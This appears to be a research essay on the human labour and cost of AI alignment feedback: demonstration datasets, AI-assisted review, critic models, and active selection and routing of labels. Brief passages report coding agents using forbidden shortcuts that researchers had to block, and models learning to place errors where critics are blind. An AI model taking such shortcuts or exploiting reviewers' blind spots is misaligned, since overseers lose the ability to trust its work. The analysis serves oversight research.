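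*A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Han, 2026) tested how performance changes with the number of runs used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, drawing them all from the same pool of 67,074 coding runs. The runs that solved their task average 47,000 tokens, close to LIMI's average. Han measured the model's loss on high-quality runs kept out of training. Loss is lower when the model predicts the agent's text more accurately.

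| Training runs, chosen at random | Loss | Fall per extra 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.910 | |
| 500 | 0.474 | 0.087 |
| 1,000 | 0.414 | 0.012 |
| 2,000 | 0.387 | 0.003 |

The first 500 runs produced 83% of the total improvement. The gains from further runs shrank quickly but did not reach zero, much as Raghavendra and colleagues found for school mathematics.

Choosing the best runs helped much less than adding more. Han scored the successful runs on how efficiently the agent worked and how it used its tools, then trained on the top ones. With 500 or 1,000 runs, this lowered the loss by less than 1% compared with choosing runs at random, while going from 500 to 1,000 runs lowered it by about 12.7%. With 2,000 runs, selection lowered the loss by 3.6%, but that advantage may come from the test, since Han chose the high-quality test runs with the same scoring system. On test runs drawn at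 random, the model trained on 2,000 selected runs and the one trained on 2,000 random runs both had a loss of 0.394.

Han's study is only weak evidence against the claim that curation can replace quantity. It has one author, tests one small model, and measures how well that model predicts text rather than whether it solves tasks. Models of this size solve only about 1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, too few to compare datasets by the number solved. A model can also lower its loss by learning how agents phrase things. After 500 runs, Han's model had learned typical openings such as "Let me start by understanding the problem", which is closer to the style LIMA teaches than to skill at fixing software.

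### Few examples can hold many hours

The number of examples understates how much data the agent datasets contain, because each run is much longer than one of LIMA's examples. LIMA's 1,000 examples total about 750,000 tokens, while LIMI's 78 runs total about 3.3 million and the 239 runs of *daVinci-Agency* about 20 million. This is true even though some of these tokens are tool output, which nobody had to write.

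Demonstration length also seems to matter in its own right. *daVinci-Agency* extended successful runs by having the agent complete more of each chain, which raised the average length from 59,000 to 85,000 tokens. This gave relative gains of up to 8% on SWE-bench and τ²-bench. If developers get better results by making each demonstration longer, N can stay small while the hours per demonstration, t, go up.

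LIMI can serve as an example for estimating what a demonstration costs. Xiao and colleagues report the number of runs, their length and who worked on them, but not the hours or pay, so any estimate depends on assumptions.

| Item | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 78 | Reported |
| People | Four doctoral students | Reported |
| Average length of a run | 42,400 tokens | Reported |
| Hours per finished run, with failed attempts | 6 | Assumed |
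| Task descriptions checked | 3,000 | Assumed; the paper says several thousand |
| Minutes per check | 3 | Assumed |
| Hourly price | $50 | Assumed |

On these figures, the runs take 468 hours and the checks 150, for a total of 618 hours, or $30,900. That is about $396 per demonstration. Six hours per run is plausible, since reading an average run once at 250 words a minute would take about two hours. The total would be $15,300 if each run took two hours and $85,500 if each took 20. Any of these sums is small for an organisation that can train a 355-billion-parameter model.

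The cost rises quickly when tasks take longer and fewer people can do them. Suppose each demonstration took a specialist a 40-hour week at $150 an hour. Then 78 demonstrations would cost $468,000, and a developer that needed a separate set for each of 500 kinds of work would pay $234 million. That is about three times the $75 million that 1,000 one-hour demonstrations of each kind would cost, for about a thirteenth as many demonstrations. LIMI's small gains outside AgencyBench are weak evidence that skills carry over well enough to reduce that total.

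Developers can avoid some of these hours by having a model produce the demonstrations. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, call manual annotation of agent tasks "intractable at scale". They had a model repeatedly attempt the 90 training tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark where agents use simulated apps for everyday jobs such as sending emails and making payments. A program checked each result, and successful runs served as examples for later attempts. The model solved more than 95% of the tasks without anyone writing a solution.

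Gupta and colleagues then put these runs in the agent's prompt instead of training on them. Showing the agent the machine-made run from the most similar task raised its score by 29 points, 16 more than showing it the same human-written run for every task. This saves human effort, but each extra run in the prompt adds about 100,000 tokens per task. The method also depends on the checking programs, which people had to write.

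### Hours that somebody else already paid for

Counting all of the students' time would still leave out most of the human work behind LIMI. Like s1, LIMI depends on earlier training, in this case OpenAI's training of GPT-5, which performed the tasks, and the agentic training that GLM-4.5 had already received.

*daVinci-Agency* reuses programmers' earlier work, some of which can be roughly estimated. Its 239 runs come from chains of up to five pull requests, so they draw on at most 1,195 accepted changes. Assuming each change took five hours to write and review, programmers spent up to about 6,000 hours on them, or 25 hours per run. The researchers did not pay for any of that time. They also had to search a pool about 50 times larger to find changes that formed usable chains.

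Whether these hours should count depends on the question. A company deciding how to spend its next dollar can ignore them, because the open models and public code exist whatever it does, so human feedback may be cheap for that company. For the field as a whole, small datasets are evidence of how well human work can be reused, but they provide little evidence of how much of it alignment needs in total.

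The difference matters most in fields without a public record of accepted work comparable to the one for open-source code. In those fields, a developer would have to pay for the hours of work that the coding studies got for free.

The inherited work also covers some parts of alignment better than others. The tests in these experiments score finished work and check little of how an agent behaves along the way. The CodeArts team did have to police this behavior, by blocking web access and commands that could reveal a project's later fixes. Where it couldn't block the commands, it counted any successful run that used them as a failure.

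An agent needs to learn not to take such shortcuts, and a very small dataset may not include any. If 2% of tasks offered a forbidden shortcut, a random set of 78 tasks would include about one or two of them, with a 21% chance of including none. A random set of 1,000 would include about 20. A developer could add such cases on purpose, but only if it knew in advance which shortcuts agents would find.

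## Does AI assistance shorten human review without losing accuracy?

A developer that cannot predict which shortcuts an agent will find still needs people to check some of the agent's runs. The estimated twentyfold saving on the agent budget assumed that AI help would halve review time, from five hours per run to 2.5. Experiments since 2022 have mostly found that people catch more errors with a model's help. Fewer have measured review time, and their results range from a large reduction to a slight increase.

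### Finding flaws and judging them

In AI-assisted review, the model's critique, summary or list of suspect steps mainly helps the reviewer find possible errors. The reviewer still has to judge whether each one is an error and how much it matters.

If F is the time spent finding, J is the time spent judging and s is how many times faster the finding becomes, a review takes:

t = F / s + J

Suppose a 60-minute review consists of 40 minutes of finding and 20 of judging. If AI help makes the finding five times faster, the finding takes eight minutes and the whole review takes 28. Even if finding took no time, the review would take 20 minutes, so speeding up the finding can make the review at most three times as fast.

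By the same formula, making finding five times faster would halve a five-hour review only if finding had taken at least 62.5% of the original time, or a little over three hours. If finding had taken half the time, the assisted review would still last three hours.

A critique can also add work, because the reviewer has to check and dismiss its mistakes. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. It raised many issues that the human reviewers had not. About 40% of these were meaningful, and a reviewer would have to dismiss the rest. In the 60-minute example, dismissing 16 points at two minutes each would cancel the 32 minutes saved.

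### What the first experiments measured

In an early OpenAI test, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write critiques and asked labelers to list as many flaws as they could in a short summary of a longer text. Some labelers also saw up to eight of the model's critiques. People had written some of the summaries to be deliberately misleading, each with a flaw that was hard to spot.

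Labelers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaws 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted labelers' points valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labelers, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be real. But labelers took slightly longer with help because they had more to write down. They had instructions to be thorough, which left little room to save time.

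A developer could still use this result to save labeling hours. If two labelers work independently and each has a 27% chance of finding a planted flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 47%. One labeler with the model's critiques did almost as well. AI help may therefore lower k, the number of judgments per item, even when it does not lower t. This helps only developers that would otherwise pay for two judgments, and OpenAI usually paid for one per comparison when it trained InstructGPT.

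*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) studied how accurately people answered multiple-choice questions that were hard for them when they could chat with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems reliably even when they know more than their supervisors. Some questions came from specialised exams. For others, participants had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story.

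| Correct answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for expert humans | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The story questions come closest to testing whether the assistant saves time. Reading a whole story takes 15 to 30 minutes. With the assistant, people got 76.8% right in five minutes, well below the 93.5% that people reached in earlier research without a time limit. Having four people vote raised accuracy, but they used 20 minutes in total, about as long as one person needs to read the story.

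Each task had only five participants. Bowman and colleagues left out the best one, who beat the model without help, because they wanted to study people who know less than the AI system they supervise. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which reviewers of real AI work cannot.

OpenAI returned to critiques with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The team paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT wrote and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the same code, using the descriptions to check which critiques caught the bug. The team used these ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

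CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than contractors who reviewed the code without help. These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. When the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than inserted, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques contained more real bugs but also more invented ones. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

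This experiment measured flaws found, not time saved. It also used short pieces of code, and McAleese and colleagues write that this setting does not represent future agents. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better trained model, but testing this would have required expensive training runs with and without the critiques.

"LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs" shows how many errors ordinary review can miss. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person rechecked the example with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second person rechecked "flawless" examples without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating.

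### Studies that timed the reviewers

Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, built a model at Meta that reads a reviewer's comment and proposes a code change to address it. In a randomised trial, reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers saw the proposed changes, because they stopped to check them, which did not help them find problems. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the changes to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers.

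In the Microsoft Research study *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether a web-browsing agent had answered a question correctly. One interface showed the agent's steps and screenshots. The other also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. Twelve people judged four answers with each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

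The new interface cut the average time by only 5%, from 233 to 221 seconds. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgments out of 48, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider a meaningful improvement. A soft limit of five minutes per answer may have hidden a larger time difference.

Nearly all of the time saving came from reviews of wrong answers. People who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds with the new interface, down from 271, while those who correctly accepted one took 211 seconds, compared with 208 before. The groups are too small to be sure of the difference, but it is plausible. Pointing to a suspect step can lead a reviewer straight to an error, while confirming that nothing is wrong still means checking everything.

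Better displays may help more when people only need to look something up, which is easier than judging whether a long piece of work is good. Without help, people tend to look for an agent's errors by reading its run from beginning to end, according to *When Should Users Check?* (2025). In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight people answered questions about agent runs. With a display designed for this purpose, they answered questions about how the agent had spent its time 59 seconds faster and questions about what files it had produced 74 seconds faster, and their overall accuracy rose from 80% to 93%.

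The largest time saving was in medicine. In *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), doctors chose liver cancer treatments with and without a model's reasoning and recommendations.

| Task | Time without and with help | Accuracy without and with help |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a web agent's answer | 233 s and 221 s | 72.9% and 77.1% |
| Choosing a treatment, resident doctors | 26.3 s and 23.5 s | 63.3% and 73.0% |
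| Choosing a treatment, more senior attending doctors | 59.2 s and 27.4 s | 66.7% and 63.2% |

The attending doctors took less than half as long but chose the best treatment slightly less often, though they did improve when the researchers counted their top three choices. The paper's claim that the model removed any trade-off between speed and accuracy is fair for the residents, but the attending doctors' first choices don't support it. The decisions took less than a minute, so the result may not apply to reviews that last hours.

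Several other studies rely on people's own impressions. In *CoGrader* (2025), instructors who graded project reports with a model's help rated the model's first round of grading 5.92 on average for efficiency but only 4.91 for the reliability of its scores. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers thought the tool saved them time. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at a Swedish software company in which developers generally preferred to start from an AI-written review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) found that developers marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved, but most saw only a minor improvement in the code. These studies are weak evidence of a time saving because people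 can easily misjudge how long their own work takes.

The agent budget depends heavily on how much time AI help saves. If it shortened the expert's 100 five-hour reviews by 5%, as in the Microsoft study, they would cost $71,250 instead of $37,500. The total saving would be about tenfold instead of twentyfold, and nearly all of it would come from sending only one run in ten to an expert.

### Code review in a company that doubled its output

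Short experiments cannot show what reviewers do when AI-written work keeps arriving faster than they can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

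The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Over the study period, human review became less common and AI review much more common.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
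| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The rates at which developers merged pull requests and later reversed them stayed roughly flat, which could mean that AI review replaced much of the human work without harming quality. But unnoticed bugs and code that is merely hard to maintain do not lead to reversals. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

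He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up mainly by bypassing human reviewers, not by reviewing faster. If the 89% in the table describes the same early months as the baseline for total volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This includes waiting time, so it does not show how many minutes reviewers spent.

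Human review has also become less common in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. For developers who run large groups of AI agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues report that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents write most of the reviews they do get.

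Reviewing AI-written code may take people more effort than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company.

These studies concern software that companies want to ship, not feedback for training models, but they suggest what might happen to a feedback programme under the same pressure. The cost per review could fall because reviewers look less closely, and the developer's records would show only the lower cost. An approval without comment, used as a training label, gives no information about what the reviewer checked.

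### People who trust the helper too much

A confident critique can mislead a reviewer who would have done better alone. In the Microsoft study, people who wrongly accepted an answer rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one. Many said the agent's process had looked reasonable. In the Anthropic experiment, participants sometimes accepted false claims that sounded plausible. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the method's maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

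Interface design can help reviewers catch wrong answers. Before their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's run. People recognised 65% of wrong answers when they saw a checklist of the task's requirements, but only 39% when they saw a flowchart of the agent's process. The comparison did not use the same mix of tasks for each design, so the tasks may explain part of the gap.

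Deference also seems to do little harm when the model is very accurate. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), AI help multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.31. That would raise the accuracy of a pathologist who is right 90% of the time to about 95%. Pathologists changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6% of readings.

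But the model in that trial was wrong only 2.3% of the time. If all the harmful changes happened when it was wrong, pathologists changed a right reading to a wrong one in about a quarter of those cases. At the same rate, a model that is wrong 20% of the time would turn about 5% of readings from right to wrong. A critic that reviews a six-hour agent run is probably less reliable than a model that classifies tissue samples.

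A developer could also ask reviewers to reach their own judgment before they see the critique. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which human-AI teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer first. But reviewers would then have to find the flaws themselves, so this protects accuracy but gives up the time saving.

### When the pair does worse than its better half

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. If an AI judge is more accurate than a reviewer, adding the reviewer may therefore cost money and lower accuracy.

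Pairs of people and AI systems usually did better than people alone, as Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* points out. According to MIT Sloan, pairs were most likely to beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI system at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues covered only studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the AI systems were older than today's. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people with the assistant beat both people alone and the model alone by about ten points or more.

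For the cost of human feedback, comparing AI-assisted people with people alone matters most when a developer has already decided that a person must make the judgment. If the developer is still deciding whether to use a person at all, the comparison with AI alone matters. Finding out which is more accurate requires trusted answers, which exist for competition problems and pathology slides but not for many long agentic tasks.

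### A helper with the same blind spots

A critic built from the same model as the system under review may miss the mistakes that system tends to make. The Microsoft interface had this weakness because the researchers based its annotations on the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the checklist marked the requirement as met.

CriticGPT found errors in ChatGPT's answers that people had missed, even though both started from the same pretrained model. Recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding it. Agents can also correct one another during long tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three X-ray experiments run by a person and a team of AI agents. Between 40% and 55% of corrections involved more than one agent, and the person detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors in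 the three experiments.

Saunders and colleagues found that their models could sometimes recognise a poor answer without being able to explain the flaw in a critique, and they saw no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models. A reviewer who reads only the critique would not learn about such a flaw.

How much this matters depends on whether the reviewer keeps looking for flaws. Suppose a person working alone finds 60% of the flaws in the 60-minute example and the critic finds 70%. Suppose also that their misses are independent and the person judges every flaw correctly.

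| What the reviewer does (invented figures) | Time | Flaws caught | Flaws caught where the critic is blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches without help | 60 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| Checks only the critic's points | 20 minutes | 70% | 0% |
| Checks the critic's points and searches too | 60 minutes or more | 88% | 60% |

Reviewers who check only the critic's points work faster and catch more flaws overall than unaided reviewers, but they miss any the critic misses. Reviewers who also search for flaws themselves catch the most but save no time. This may explain why reviewers in the study by Saunders and colleagues found many more flaws but worked no faster.

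Training makes the blind spots more serious because a model that learns from reviewers' judgments is rewarded for any flaw they consistently miss. Over many rounds, its mistakes may shift towards the ones the critic does not flag. McAleese and colleagues raise the related concern that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones that make RLHF work less well.

A developer can watch for this by having people do some reviews without the critic. If nine reviews in ten took 28 minutes with help and the tenth took 60 minutes without it, the average would be about 31 minutes, so the check would use little of the time saved. But the check can reveal only flaws that people can find without help, and in the CriticGPT experiment, contractors without help missed more bugs than the model did.

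## Can expert effort be confined to the hard cases?

Sending only one run in ten to an expert accounts for a factor of ten in the estimated twentyfold saving on the agent budget. Developers can choose those runs by active selection or by routing, and experiments on chat answers and short classification tasks have reported large cuts in human labelling with both. Both methods look for items the model is unsure about, so when it is confidently wrong, the item is treated as easy and no expert sees it. To find out how common such mistakes are, someone has to review a random sample of the items that weren't sent to experts.

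### How a model picks items for people

In active selection, a developer starts with a large pool of unlabelled items and a model that has had little training on the task. A program ranks the items by how much the model would probably learn from a human judgment on each. People judge the top-ranked items, the developer trains the model on their judgments, and the process repeats with a new ranking.

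The ranking needs a measure of uncertainty, and the simplest is the model's own probability. A classifier's prediction is most uncertain when it gives an ad a 50% chance of being clickbait, and nearly certain at 2% or 98%. Another option is to train several models and look for items on which they disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did with clips of Atari games.

These measures can pick different items. If every model in a group gives each option in a comparison a 50% chance, their predictions are uncertain but agree, and a person's answer would add little information for training them. If half of the models give one option a 90% chance and the other half give it 10%, a person's answer is evidence about which half is wrong.

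Routing uses a similar score when the developer needs a label on every item. A program sends the uncertain items to people and accepts a model's label for the rest. Active selection usually leaves the items it skips out of the training set, whereas routing includes the items that people don't label, along with any confident mistakes in the model's labels.

### Google's unsafe ads

Krause and Chang wanted a language model to recognise ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait. Fewer than 1% of the ads Google handles are clickbait, so an expert who labelled 450 ads at random would see about four examples. Their selection process works as follows:

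1. A language model reads a written description of clickbait, sometimes with a few examples, and labels a large set of ads as clickbait or benign.
2. A program groups similar ads into clusters, separately for each label. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model is probably confusing the two.
3. Within each overlap, the program finds the ads that are most alike but have opposite labels, and experts judge those pairs. If there are too many pairs for the budget, the program favours ones that cover more of the range of ads.
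4. Developers split the expert labels at random, test the model on one part and fine-tune it on the other. They then repeat the process with the fine-tuned model.

The loop stops when the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with one another, or when its agreement with them stops improving.

Krause and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. Two annotators who each call 95% of ads benign without looking at them will agree on 90.5% of ads, but their kappa is 0.

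The team fine-tuned two small Gemini models on an easier and a harder task. It compared training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with training on selected ads that experts had labelled, about 450 for the easier task and 250 for the harder one.

| Agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.24 | 0.13 |
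| 1.8-billion-parameter model, selected expert labels | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, crowd labels | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 3.25-billion-parameter model, selected expert labels | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Crowd workers | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Other experts | 0.81 | 0.78 |

A few hundred expert labels did at least as well as 100,000 crowd labels in every case, but only the larger model improved, by 55% to 65%. The smaller model may have been too weak to learn more from better labels. About 40% of the selected ads broke the policy. If the model and the experts each label 40% of the ads as violations, they agree on about 79% of ads at a kappa of 0.56 and 69% at 0.36, while two experts agree on about 91%. The models stopped improving after five or six rounds, still well short of the experts.

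Besides the 250 to 450 training ads, experts labelled 150 to 250 ads for testing. Pairs of experts rated the training ads, and if pairs also rated the test ads, the experts made roughly 800 to 1,300 judgments in total. Even then, the expert labels would cost less overall than the crowd labels unless each expert judgment cost more than about 77 times as much as a crowd label. The developer can also retrain the model with a few hundred new labels when a policy changes.

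The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from selection, because the two training sets differed in who labelled the ads, which ads they contained and what share broke the policy (about 5% in the crowd data). A model trained on expert labels for randomly chosen ads would have helped to separate these effects. Krause and Chang attribute much of the gain to label quality. In their experience, expert labels reliably beat crowd labels only when the experts agree with one another at a kappa above 0.8.

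Another weakness is that the test labels come from the same selected pairs as the training labels, so the scores measure how well the models handle confusing ads, not how many bad ads they miss in ordinary traffic. If the starting model confidently labeled a new kind of scam as a normal ad, and no similar ad had the opposite label, no expert would see the scam for either training or testing.

### Choosing comparisons by what they would teach

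Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied active selection to preference comparisons, using a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma. In ordinary "offline" RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons from the starting model's responses and then train on them. The team instead updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons, so each new comparison was between responses from the current model.

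They also built a reward model that tracks its own uncertainty. It has 100 small extra networks, which add less than 5% to its size, and each one gives its own prediction of which response a person would prefer. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. The program chooses the pair (A, B) on which the networks disagree most:

maximise Var_z [ P_z(A preferred to B) ], for z = 1, …, 100

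P_z is the prediction of network z, and the variance is over all 100 networks. This method is called information-directed exploration. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The program's least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. Its most informative pair is "positive" and "Neutral", because choosing between them shows which reading is right.

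Frequent updating was known to make the language model's performance suddenly collapse after a while. The team prevented this, without having to slow down training, by adding what it calls an affirmative nudge. In the training step, a response gets a signal of p − ½, where p is the predicted chance that it beats its rival, so a response with a 70% chance gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number to both. If that number were 0.01, the signals would be +0.21 and −0.19, so training would slightly favour the model's own responses overall.

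The full method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline RLHF with 200,000. At $2.50 per chat comparison, the rate in the earlier invented budget, that would cut the cost from $500,000 to less than $50,000. The tenfold reduction comes from both updating frequently and choosing informative pairs, so selection accounts for only part of it.

The team simulated all of these choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator then judged how often the trained model's responses beat those of the starting model. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are more likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than Gemma, so its preferences are more complex than anything Gemma does. But the simulator draws its choices from the same formula that the reward model is built to fit, and real people may not follow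 that formula as closely. The simulator also takes no longer on a difficult pair than on an easy one.

The paper's headline figure of a thousandfold gain is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's results:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting model, n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted constants. According to the fitted curves, a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with offline RLHF. The experiments used at most 200,000 training prompts, so the prediction for offline RLHF extrapolates 5,000 times beyond the data.

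Choosing comparisons by uncertainty can also waste people's time. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves this for a family of methods that favour answers that might turn out to be good. Suppose there are three possible answers, and one is better than the other two. The method's estimates of how the two poor answers compare with the good one are uncertain, so it keeps trying the poor ones. But it draws both answers in each comparison from the same model, which now strongly favours the poor answers. People therefore mostly compare the poor answers with each other, which gives no information about the good one.

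Li and Yan show that in one such case the method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for a very long time. How long depends on the ratio of the largest possible reward to the penalty for drifting from the original model. At a ratio of ten, it is more than 11,000 comparisons. Their solution is to compare an answer from the newest model with one from the previous model, but their guarantee covers only a simplified setting with a fixed list of answers and no prompts. Asghari and colleagues' rule scores pairs directly, which should help, but it can choose only among the 16 responses the current model writes.

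Frequent updating would be difficult with long agentic tasks. At 64 comparisons per round, 20,000 comparisons take about 313 rounds. If each comparison took an expert five hours, eight experts working full time would need a week per round, or six years in total. Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, address part of this problem. In their method, people compare whole runs, which are collected in large batches so that many people can judge at once. The method picks the pairs to compare in each batch with optimal experimental design, a statistical technique for choosing the most informative measurements. They report results competitive with training on the true reward after few comparisons. Their theory assumes that the value of a run is a weighted sum of known features, which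 is much simpler than judging a research project.

They also point out that an agent has to get into the right situation before it can produce an informative run to show people. That may take many attempts, each of which uses computing time.

### Many cheap labels and a few good ones

A developer can buy both cheap and expert labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget when a good label costs $1 and an unreliable one costs ten cents. These prices are relative, with $1 defined as the cost of one good label. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the cheap labels and then on the good ones, using short questions turned into yes-or-no classification tasks.

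The best split between cheap and good labels depended on the budget. With very little money, it was best to buy only cheap labels, because a few dozen good ones are too few to train on. A mixture worked best at intermediate budgets, and buying only good labels worked best at large ones. The table gives the best accuracy for each budget, averaged over three sets of questions, along with two variations on the method.

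| Budget | Best share of cheap labels, basic method | Accuracy, basic method | Good labels spent on the items the model is least sure about | Two examples added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 87% | 88% |

With a $257 budget and 90% cheap labels, a developer gets about 1,220 cheap labels and 135 good ones, and spends almost the same amount on each kind. Using the good labels for uncertain items helped at only one budget, by two points, which is within the variation between training runs. Adding two examples to the prompt helped more at most budgets and cost almost nothing. Ye and Benton also found that selection was no better than chance, so a developer can't assume that labeling uncertain items helps more than labeling random ones.

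Mallen and Belrose assumed the price of the cheap labels. The labels came from a small model that they had first trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would cost $8,000 at their prices, about twice the largest budget in the table. This doesn't undermine the comparison, because they use the small model as a stand-in for any cheap and unreliable source. But a developer would have to find a source that is actually cheap.

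Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a broad test of academic knowledge, 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama-3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama-3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten examples, although OpenAI's earlier training may have made that test especially easy for it. Mallen and Belrose did not test accuracy above 99%, because their benchmarks have too many errors to measure it. They say good labels could matter either more or less in that range, which matters most for safety.

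Cheap labels are least useful when their errors are all in the same direction. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies combining a small set of human comparisons with a larger set from an AI judge whose preferences differ from people's. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two correct answers 60% of the time and the AI judge prefers it 40% of the time. Collecting 100,000 AI labels instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of the judge's 40% but gets no closer to people's 60%. To find and correct the gap, the developer needs human judgments on some of the same kinds of comparisons.

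### Sending each item to a model or a person

*RLTHF* sends only the hard preference pairs to people. GPT-4o first labels every pair of responses, and the developers train a reward model on those labels. They then rank the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores favor the response GPT-4o preferred. They keep the labels at the top of the ranking and reverse those at the bottom without human review. People judge the pairs just above the bottom, where the scores don't clearly favor either response. The developers add these human labels to the training data, retrain the reward model and repeat the process.

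The researchers tested this on two datasets, HH-RLHF (comparisons between chatbot responses) and TL;DR (comparisons between summaries). They report how often the reward model agreed with people's choices on separate test data.

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a human label | 6% | 7% |
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after routing | 89.6% | 88.0% |
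| Win rate of a model trained on GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with the same number of human labels placed at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with routing | 58.1% | 62.3% |
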